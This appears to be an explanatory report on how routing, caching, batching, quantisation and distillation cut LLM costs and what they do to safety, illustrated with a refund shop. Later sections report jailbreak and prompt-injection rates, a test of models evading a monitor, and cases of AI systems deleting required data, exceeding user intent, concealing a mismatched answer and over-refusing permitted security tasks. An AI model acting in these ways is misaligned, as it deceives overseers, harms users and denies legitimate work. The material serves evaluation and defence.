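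Even by Amazon's figures, Claude could have accounted for most of the cost. In the shop's cascade, the large model receives 30% of requests but accounts for 86% of spending. If a company reports only the share of traffic its cheap model handles, readers learn little about how much it has saved.

Business Insider obtained the internal documents, from late 2025 and early 2026, that showed Alexa+ moving traffic to Amazon's own models. According to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), Amazon also turned to more caching and fixed responses. A fixed response to a command such as turning on a light can avoid the need for a language model.

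Amazon has a growing financial reason to make this shift. Under an early investment deal, it could use some of Anthropic's capacity free for 18 months, according to NBC Miami. The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) reports that Amazon will pay by the token from 2027 under a renegotiated contract. When a call to the larger model costs nothing extra, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies it. Once each call has a price, the same router should send fewer requests to Claude, even if neither model has changed. Engadget's *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant* mentions users who had trouble with basic requests that earlier versions of Alexa had handled, but routing may not be the cause.

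If a job is narrow enough, a cheaper model may do all of it. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two Amazon engineers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a specialised decision model in one of the world's largest internal ticketing systems. The saving is Amazon's own claim. This approach needs no router, but it also leaves no larger model to handle difficult tickets.

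Companies can now rent routing as a service. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business added "smart routing" to its Bedrock Gateway on 1 December 2026, along with spending limits for users and groups. In Amazon's example, research staff get a higher limit than accountants. A company that follows this example should first check how much errors would cost in each group, since a mistake in the accounts may cost more than a failed experiment.

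### Where routing goes wrong

**Some hard requests look easy.** "Where is my refund?" may be a simple question about a date, or it may come from a customer who returned half of an order paid for in two currencies. A router could send both requests to the small model because the words are the same. A cascade is more likely to tell them apart, unless the small model is confident in a wrong answer. In the shop's example, requests that the small model keeps account for 3.5 of the 5.9 points of error.

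The shop can find these mistakes only by checking requests that it would otherwise not review. Reviewing 200 of them a month costs $400, nearly a third of the $1,300 that the cascade saves on 10,000 requests compared with the large model. At an error rate of 5%, the sample would contain about ten mistakes, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles but not if it rises to 6%.

**A conversation can switch between models.** If each message has an independent 30% chance of going to the large model, 83% of five-message conversations will involve both models. The small model may promise a refund that the large one then refuses. Switching also wastes cached input, because one model can't reuse input cached for another. Processing a 20,000-token conversation with GPT-6 Sol would cost $0.04 as new input, compared with $0.004 at the cached rate.

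The shop could instead let a conversation move up to the large model but never back down. This prevents repeated switching but loses much of the saving. With the same 30% chance per message, the large model would answer 61% of the messages in a five-message conversation. The share would probably be lower in practice, because difficult messages tend to come in the same conversations. Choosing a model once, at the start, is cheaper, but the small model would then keep answering even if an easy conversation became a dispute.

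**Thresholds go out of date.** Suppose a new version of the small model is no more accurate but more confident, so it passes 10% of requests to the larger model instead of 30%. The average cost per request falls from $0.07 to $0.03. But if the small model is wrong on a quarter of the additional requests it keeps, the total error rate rises from 5.9% to 9.3%. At $10 per error, the shop saves $0.04 per request on tokens but loses $0.34 more to errors.

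A price change can also make a threshold outdated. If the shop's large model halved in price, as OpenAI's Sol line did in September 2026, it would cost $0.10 per request, and the cascade's break-even price would fall from $6.80 to about $3.20. A shop whose errors cost $5 would then do better to send every request to the large model instead of using the cascade, if waiting costs nothing.

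## Making the same model cheaper or faster to run

A router saves money by giving some requests to a weaker model. A provider can also make every request cheaper by running the same model more efficiently. Prompt caching, batching and speculative decoding leave the model unchanged, so its answers should be as good as before. Quantisation replaces the model with a less precise version and distillation replaces it with a smaller one, so either may give worse answers.

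A company that buys from a provider controls only some of the ways to make a model cheaper or faster to run. The refund shop can arrange its prompts to make better use of the cache, pay for more or less speed and, if it uses an open-weight model, choose who runs it.

### Prompt caching

As a model reads a prompt, it calculates numbers for each token that it uses again when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, the provider can keep the numbers for that text from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. This saves computation and shortens the wait for the first token of the response. The model still has to process everything after the first difference between the prompts.

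Suppose each of the shop's prompts contains 8,000 tokens of refund policy and a 500-token complaint. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the input costs $0.017 without caching and $0.0026 when the provider already has the policy stored. If the harness puts the current time at the top of the prompt, no two prompts start with the same text, so the provider can't reuse the stored policy. The shop can avoid this by putting the policy first and anything that changes after it.

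Providers delete stored text after a while, and customers pay the 25% surcharge again each time it has to be stored again. At these prices, caching saves money only if more than about 22% of requests arrive while the policy is still stored. A shop that gets one request every few hours may spend less without caching.

Semantic caching returns a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, so a customer could get an answer that was right only for someone else.

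### Batching and price tiers

To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for one user. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that the chips generate a token for each request every time they read the weights.

The table shows the effect for a model with 70 billion parameters, assuming a machine that costs $10 an hour and takes 14 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.2 milliseconds for each request.

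| Requests in batch | Time per token | Time for a 200-token reply | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 ms | 2.8 s | $39.44 |
| 10 | 16 ms | 3.2 s | $4.44 |
| 100 | 34 ms | 6.8 s | $0.94 |
| 400 | 94 ms | 18.8 s | $0.65 |

Processing ten requests together instead of one at a time cuts the cost per request by 89% and makes each customer wait 13% longer. Going from 100 requests at a time to 400 cuts the cost per request by 31% but nearly triples the wait.

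Price tiers let customers choose a point on this curve. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 doubles the price to $16/$80 for up to 2.5 times the speed. Providers can deliver such a tier with smaller batches, speculative decoding and faster chips. Batch tiers offer lower prices for work that can wait. When OpenAI and Anthropic introduced theirs in 2024, both charged half the normal price and promised results within 24 hours. The same discount would bring Fable 5.2 down to $4/$20, a quarter of the fast price.

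The right tier depends on how much it costs to save time and how much that time is worth. Suppose a request to Fable 5.2 has 5,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost $0.08 at the standard price. If the standard tier generates 50 tokens per second and fast mode reaches its full 2.5 times that speed, fast mode saves 12 seconds for an extra $0.08, or $24 per hour saved. That is worth paying when the shop's customers are waiting, since it values their time at $36 an hour, but not when a call-centre worker paid $20.59 an hour is waiting. Batch tiers suit tasks that need only one call to the model. An agent that makes 20 calls, each depending on the last, could take up to 20 days if every call waited up to a day.

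### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. On a lightly loaded machine, checking four tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chips read the large model's weights once either way. The system keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one the large model rejects, and the large model then adds one token.

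If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, a draft of four gives an average of:

**1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens per pass**

If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, drafting four adds 20% to the time per pass, so generation is about 2.8 times as fast. At a 50% acceptance rate, each pass yields only 1.9 tokens on average, and generation is 1.6 times as fast. Predictable text, such as standard code, therefore speeds up more than unusual text.

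The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the small model would write "approved" 80% of the time and "refused" 20% of the time, while the large model would write "approved" 60% of the time and "refused" 40%. The system keeps every drafted "refused" and three-quarters of the drafts of "approved", and changes the rest to "refused". It therefore writes "approved" 60% of the time, as the large model would alone. A provider could gain more speed by also accepting near misses, but the output would no longer match the large model's probabilities.

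Speculative decoding helps less on a busy machine. Large batches leave the chips little spare capacity for arithmetic, and about a third of the checking in the 80% example is wasted.

### Why unchanged models give different answers

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Cancelling the two large numbers before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

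The software that runs a model splits long sums in whichever way is fastest for the size of the batch. The number of other customers using the server can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model computes. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Even at a temperature of zero, the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the same effect could change a borderline refund decision.

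The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 55, which the lab reduced to 42 by improving one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach.

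Identical answers help with debugging or reconstructing a disputed decision. But they don't make the shop's erratic agent right more often, and a typo in the complaint could still change the agent's decision.

The choice of inference engine, the program that runs the model, can matter much more than rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines and a reference program on five open-weight models, using the same weights, prompts and hardware, a temperature of zero and one request at a time. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. Llama 3.1 8B also lost ten points with Ollama. However, each of the three Qwen3 models' scores on the same test varied by at most 0.4 points between engines.

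Pape and colleagues traced the differences to rounding, optimisations such as prompt caching, and default settings that users can correct. The largest gaps probably come from settings. On hard science questions, for example, the distilled DeepSeek model's answers averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with the reference program, which is hard to explain by rounding. A company that changes engines to save money should therefore repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same model.

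### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. The 4-bit version needs fewer chips, and they read less data from memory for each token.

The speedup depends on the batch size. In the example above, reading a quarter of the data would cut the time per token from 14.2 to 3.7 milliseconds for a single user. With 400 requests in the batch, it would fall only from 94 to 83.5 milliseconds, because most of that time goes to work other than reading weights.

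Four bits can represent only 16 values. Quantisation software usually divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If a group's 16 values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2. But if the group also contains a weight of 7, the values may have to be 1 apart, and 0.23 rounds to 0. This is why the better methods give unusually large weights special treatment.

An average score can hide the damage in two ways. First, errors accumulate over long tasks. If quantisation adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it ruins 2% of 20-step tasks but 39% of 500-step tasks. Second, the losses may fall on rare requests. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60% on a type that makes up 2% of requests, the average falls by 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found in coding agents. At $10 per error, that drop would still cost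 the shop $0.06 per request, six times the quick model's whole bill.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that Moonshot checks other companies' versions of Kimi partly with mathematics problems that have very long answers, because short tests miss damage from quantisation.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that the length of replies matters. It tested eight endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) that served 4-bit versions of two open-weight models, using a method that flags answers untypical of the original model. With replies of up to 30 tokens, no endpoint failed more than 1.3% of the trials. With replies of up to 400 tokens, the three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B passed every trial, but the five that served Gemma-4-31B failed between 2% and 53% of them.

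Quantisation may not explain all of these failures. Four of the five Gemma endpoints also did not apply the requested temperature. The fifth failed 13.5% of the time, about as often as an endpoint with no stated precision that did not apply the requested temperature. The method also measures how much the answers differ rather than how good they are. Mei and colleagues set it to tolerate some 4-bit versions.

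A developer may also intend a model to run at 4-bit precision. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2 Thinking at 4-bit precision, which lets it adapt to the rounding. A buyer should compare a provider's version with the one the developer tested, rather than assume that more bits are always better. Quantisation can also change what a model refuses to do, so refusals need a separate test.

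### Distillation

Distillation usually changes more than quantisation does, because the result is a different model. A small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model's answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The student can learn a way of solving problems from fairly few examples, but it can store fewer facts and is trained only on the kinds of request its developer included.

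The scores that Pape and colleagues measured with SGLang suggest what a buyer may lose with a smaller model.

| Test | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.7 | 90.5 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 34.9 | 31.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 23.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

Qwen3 4B scores almost as high on school mathematics as a model more than seven times its size, but only about a quarter as high on obscure facts. The distilled DeepSeek model did worse than the smaller Qwen3 4B on all four tests, so distilling from a well-known model doesn't guarantee a good result. None of these comparisons is between a distilled model and its own teacher, so they can't show how much performance was lost in distillation.

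A distilled model can be an excellent buy for a narrow job, but its developer's claims need careful reading. Microsoft, for instance, compared its small Excel model with GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how the model does on less common ones. The shop should test a distilled assistant separately on rare cases such as foreign currencies and partial returns.

### Whether providers serve the same model equally well

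Several providers often sell the same open-weight model, and their customers mostly can't see the choices described above. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test of whether an endpoint's answers match those of the original model, and applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different model would have. Only two of the nine providers disclosed methods that could alter the answers: Together.ai mentioned quantisation and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching.

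Different answers aren't necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much an endpoint's answers differed and how much its accuracy on coding tasks differed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed.

The quality of Kimi K2 can differ greatly between providers. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across providers, and promotes a test that compares their tool calls (structured requests a model makes to look up an order, for example) with those of Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's run of the test on vLLM, another popular engine. From about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones, while the same model on vLLM produced 218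 valid calls. A provider with that setup could have charged half of Moonshot's price and still cost about three times as much per valid call.

Tool calls failed because vLLM left out the marker that tells Kimi to begin its reply, garbled some empty messages in the conversation history, and discarded calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format. Neither quantisation nor a smaller model was the cause. Fixing the prompts raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, but roughly a quarter of all calls were still invalid, often because the model called tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate.

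Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when other providers look unreliable, but an outside engineer found the faults and the tests are public. Moonshot also traced many complaints about Kimi K2 Thinking to customers' or providers' settings, and now locks the temperature at 1 in thinking mode. Developers' own services can fail too, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

Price is a poor guide to these differences. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied providers of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's, but speed varied widely and some providers had lower limits on prompt length. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% to nearly 5%. Some providers reported failed requests as successful, so the refund assistant could treat an empty reply as an answer.

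Li and colleagues estimated that choosing among providers cut the cost of running Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with official prices. They didn't check whether the cheaper answers were equally good, and several of the researchers work for a company that runs a service for routing requests among providers.

Unofficial resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on 11 such platforms and found 12 whose answers didn't fit the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the test and so the ones where substitution would save the reseller the most.

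### How a buyer can check

A buyer can find most serious problems with a few inexpensive tests.

1. **Compare results on real work.** The shop should send the same requests, with the same settings, to the developer's own service and to the cheaper provider. The sample should include long and rare requests, and the shop should compare correct decisions, valid tool calls, reply lengths and waiting times. If both services are right about 90% of the time, separate samples of 200 requests will reliably reveal only large gaps, of perhaps eight points or more.
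2. **Use the developer's test if there is one.** EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* is a ready-made version of the tool-call test for Kimi K2. Moonshot's newer and broader set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a small buyer may want to run only the parts that match its work.
3. **Test for a different model.** The method of Gao and colleagues compares about ten answers per prompt from each of two sources, and each of their audits cost under $1. It needs only text, so it can also compare a reseller of a closed model with the developer's service.
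4. **Look for partial substitution.** A provider might use a cheaper model for only a tenth of requests. To detect this, Mei and colleagues run the advertised model themselves and measure how surprising each of 200 replies is to it. They adjust for the provider's temperature and count the extreme cases. In one setup, more than seven out of 200 counted as a failure.
5. **Repeat the tests with ordinary requests.** *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Providers also change their software, so an old result may no longer apply.

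The test for partial substitution costs under $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip, but it requires an open-weight model. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. No ordinary honest endpoint failed the test more than 6.9% of the time. The test almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous version when replies were long. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the partial substitutions, because it had to allow for all the settings that honest providers use. The company that developed the new test produced these results.

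*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that a result covers only the answers in the sample, so passing such a test doesn't prove that a provider is honest. A provider can also fail for reasons other than fraud. One endpoint that openly added its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of the trials with short replies and 99% with long ones. The shop should ask the provider for an explanation, then compare the saving with the cost of any additional errors. If each error costs $10, a provider that saves half a cent per request loses the shop money once it causes more than one additional error per 2,000 requests.

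## Checking what each saving does to safety

A cheaper version of the refund assistant can settle ordinary requests as well as the old one and still be easier to misuse. After any change that saves money or time, a company should retest five properties.

- **Refusal of dangerous requests.** The assistant should decline to help with malware or weapons, even though it works for a shop.
- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules.
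- **Resistance to planted instructions.** An agent reads text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide orders in it. This attack is also called prompt injection.
- **Staying within authorised scope.** An assistant that may issue refunds shouldn't also delete an order because that seemed useful.
- **Honesty about failure.** If the order lookup fails, the assistant should report it instead of guessing.

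### Why capability tests miss these losses

Capability tests mostly measure how many ordinary questions a model answers correctly. They include no attackers and few requests that a model should refuse. A change could therefore lower the share of dangerous requests an assistant refuses from 99% to 90% without affecting its scores on mathematics, coding or refund decisions. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) is named after this problem.

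The average success rate of attacks also understates the danger, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The right measure is therefore pass@k applied to the attacker, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single planted instruction worked against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success.

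Companies may also measure safety and capability at different settings. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment, which covers most usage, and capability tests at maximum effort. Both choices are reasonable, but a customer who buys the model for its best capability score can't tell from these results how safe it is at maximum effort.

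A model's result on one safety test doesn't show how it will do on another. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with single messages and 24.68% in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while for Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by 34.74 percentage points.

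### Reasoning effort

The idea that longer reasoning makes a model safer dates from early reasoning models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how well OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks with varying amounts of reasoning and no special training against those attacks. In some tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem or answer a question from a web page while planted text demanded a different output. When the rules were this clear, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

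The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without telling them which level they faced. The researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

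Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. On the second measure, levels above 3 added little benefit, a difference of one or two prompts out of 80.

More reasoning made no clear difference when the line between harmful and acceptable answers was vague. At every level of reasoning, an automated attacker got answers graded as harmful within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to the grading, which penalised some answers that OpenAI's policies may allow. They also point out that a model must have learned its rules and be able to tell instructions from data before it can apply the rules to an unfamiliar case. Their experiments show that reasoning helps a model apply rules, but a company can't expect more reasoning to make up for a rule the model never learned.

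Two later studies found further limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 could also resist attacks better with more reasoning. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. So a shop that shows customers its assistant's reasoning could make the assistant less safe by raising the effort. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and that model size didn't explain the results. Higher effort may be a poor substitute for training a model against attacks.

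In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over several messages by 44.83 percentage points. A company that turned reasoning off to save tokens could lose that protection without seeing any change in a single-message test.

The July 2026 Opus 5 system card compares models with thinking on and off. The table gives the share of planted instructions that succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

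| Model | Thinking | Coding | Controlling a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut successful attacks by more than half in coding but nearly doubled them in browsing. The browsing result probably isn't chance, because attackers succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and in 60 without it. OpenAI had found something similar when it compared earlier Claude models with o3 and o4-mini. Claude resisted one kind of jailbreak better with reasoning disabled.

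Thinking made little difference to Opus 5's robustness. All the successful attacks on it in the computer tests came from one of 14 scenarios, so the gap between 0.54% and 0.39% isn't meaningful. Choosing a more robust model mattered far more here than turning thinking on or off. The comparison doesn't cover different effort levels, such as high and medium. For refusals of harmful computer tasks, Anthropic averages the results with and without thinking for its Opus and Sonnet models, which hides any effect of thinking.

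The shop can use these numbers to make a rough estimate of what the lost safety would cost. Suppose lower effort saves $0.02 per request, or $200 a month on 10,000 requests, and ten complaints a month contain planted instructions. If the attacks' success rate rose by ten percentage points, about as much as for Opus 4.8 in coding, the shop would pay one more fraudulent refund a month. The change would still save money if the shop capped automatic refunds at $100, but not if the cap were $500. Most dishonest customers are less skilled than the attackers in these tests, so the real rise could be smaller.

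Higher effort also has risks. Anthropic's pilot users reported that Opus 5 sometimes did worse at higher effort and got stuck rechecking answers it had already verified. Those are users' impressions, but they fit what happened with GLM-5.2, which did more checks at max effort and then deleted something it was required to keep. A company that raises effort to reduce errors should therefore test whether the agent stays within its scope.

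### Smaller and distilled models

Comparing small and large models from different years can mislead, because safety training has changed quickly. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, alongside its predecessor and the larger Opus 5.5.

| Test, without additional safeguards | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
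| Refused harmful computer tasks | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Attacker succeeded with planted instructions within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refused harmful requests about as often as Opus 5.5. The 3.3-point difference on the coding test amounts to two of its 61 harmful requests. Haiku was more vulnerable than Opus to planted instructions, mostly when it controlled a computer through the screen. Attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time there, compared with 4.0% for tool use and 0.2% for coding. If the refund assistant only calls tools, the 4.0% rate is more relevant to the shop than the average.

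The gap between the two generations of Haiku is much wider than the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A company still running Haiku 4.5 could probably gain more security by moving to Haiku 5.5 than it would lose by choosing Haiku 5.5 over Opus 5.5. Haiku 4.5 also shows why a general safety rating isn't enough. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it compared favourably with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on many measures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), but its 83.2% result for planted instructions came from a later test.

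Two tests disagree on whether the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family are easier to attack. In Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against the flagship Sol, 30.4% against the mid-range Terra and 43.9% against the small Luna. OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in outside content gave the reverse order, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests used different attacks, and each company has an interest in the outcome. A customer attracted by Luna's 80% price cut can't tell from these figures whether it is less safe than the larger models, and should test it with the documents and tools it will use.

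Sometimes the cheaper model clearly does better. In the browsing test, planted instructions succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, and in 29.7% against the more capable Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 also refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 (92.37% against 89.00%). But it completed only 91.55% of the permitted security tasks in that test, while Opus 5 completed 99.82%, so its caution also hindered legitimate users.

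Older findings on model size are also mixed. Zaremba and colleagues cite one study in which models trained with more compute tended to be less resistant to jailbreaks, and another in which larger models were modestly more robust, but not consistently.

Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of Anthropic's measures of misleading behaviour. But Sonnet 5.5 more often stuck to its beliefs under pressure, and was slightly less likely to use, without telling the user, a solution it had found on the computer. A company should therefore choose the honesty test that matches the failure it is worried about.

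**More capable models can do more damage.** Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. On one test, when the monitor couldn't read their reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. When the monitor could read the reasoning, both models almost always failed. Turning reasoning off to save tokens may therefore make a company's monitor less useful, though Anthropic tested hiding the reasoning from the monitor, not turning it off.

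A more capable model can also be less safe. Some of Anthropic's products pass sensitive requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment, but Anthropic considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. Claude Sonnet 5 performs better as an agent than previous Sonnet models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates its alignment risk as higher than theirs, though still very low. Even an upgrade at the same size needs a safety test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

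**Distillation needs a separate test.** None of these comparisons is between a distilled model and its teacher, so they don't measure how distillation affects safety. It could still make a model less safe. If the shop trained a small model on 50,000 of a larger model's ordinary refund decisions, the student might never see its teacher ignore a planted instruction. The training could also weaken what the student already knew. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning (further training) reduced a model's safety even when the new examples were harmless. Distilling into an existing model is a form of fine-tuning, so it may have the same effect.

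### Quantisation

Even the small changes quantisation makes to a model's weights can affect refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* warns that safety behaviour may depend on mechanisms that work under normal conditions but fail after disturbances such as rounding, random noise or hardware faults.

Studies disagree on how much quantisation harms safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) concludes from earlier work that quantisation generally weakens safety, but not steadily as the number of bits falls. Quantisation can even make a model refuse more. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. In Lee's 2025 study of jailbreaks, 4-bit models kept much of their quality but still had considerable vulnerabilities. A buyer therefore can't predict the effect on safety from the number of bits.

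A model's refusal rate can stay the same while the requests it refuses change. Suppose the original model and its 4-bit version each refuse 490 of 500 dangerous requests, or 98%, but the 4-bit version answers eight that the original refused and refuses eight that the original answered. The shop should compare the two versions request by request, then run the original twice on the same requests to see how many answers change by chance.

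*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) applies a stricter control by comparing the effect of 4-bit rounding with that of other disturbances of the same size. If both change safety behaviour equally, the cause is the model's general fragility, and another rounding method of similar precision may not help.

Providers can also quantise the numbers a model stores for tokens it has already read, which take up a lot of memory in long conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies how this affects safety, using 1,894 prompts that include dangerous requests, jailbreaks, 450 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 541 tests of following instructions. Researchers can use this mix to tell whether a model has lost its caution, become too cautious or got worse at following instructions. A shop that asks a provider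 only about the precision of the weights would not find out about this kind of quantisation.

The same study shows how small samples can mislead. For two of its models, a trial with 20 prompts found no changed answers at the part of the model being examined, so the researchers increased the number to 50. When 20 randomly chosen prompts produce no changed answers, the true rate of changed answers could plausibly still be as high as 14%.

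*Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a method for restoring safety after quantisation. It also tests quantisation without training examples and with different sets of them, from openly harmful ones to ordinary helpful ones. Some quantisation methods fine-tune the model as they compress it, and a provider may choose the training examples only for usefulness. *Aligned but Fragile* proposes a training method meant to make safety behaviour withstand later disturbances. Both proposed methods require access to the weights, so a customer of a closed model has to rely on the provider.

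Outside researchers can quantise only models whose weights they can obtain. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small, and may not apply to the versions of frontier models that companies serve. A large model with extensive safety training might tolerate quantisation better, but that is still a guess.

### Shorter answers

Shorter answers are sometimes safer. In conversations about disordered eating, Anthropic counted Opus 5.5's shorter replies as an improvement over Opus 5, because a person in distress may be unable to work through a long, complex text. Opus 5.5 also had a warmer tone and was less likely to introduce personal figures, such as an estimated body mass index, that could become targets. Anthropic's review therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from length.

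A short answer may leave out the sentence that would have revealed a problem. While monitoring Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model had calculated an answer of 3,300 to a multiple-choice accounting question and seen that this wasn't among the options. It guessed 3,600 and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. Nobody had asked for a shorter answer, and Anthropic found misleading answers this serious in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But a shop that asks for one-line decisions removes the same kind of evidence from every reply.

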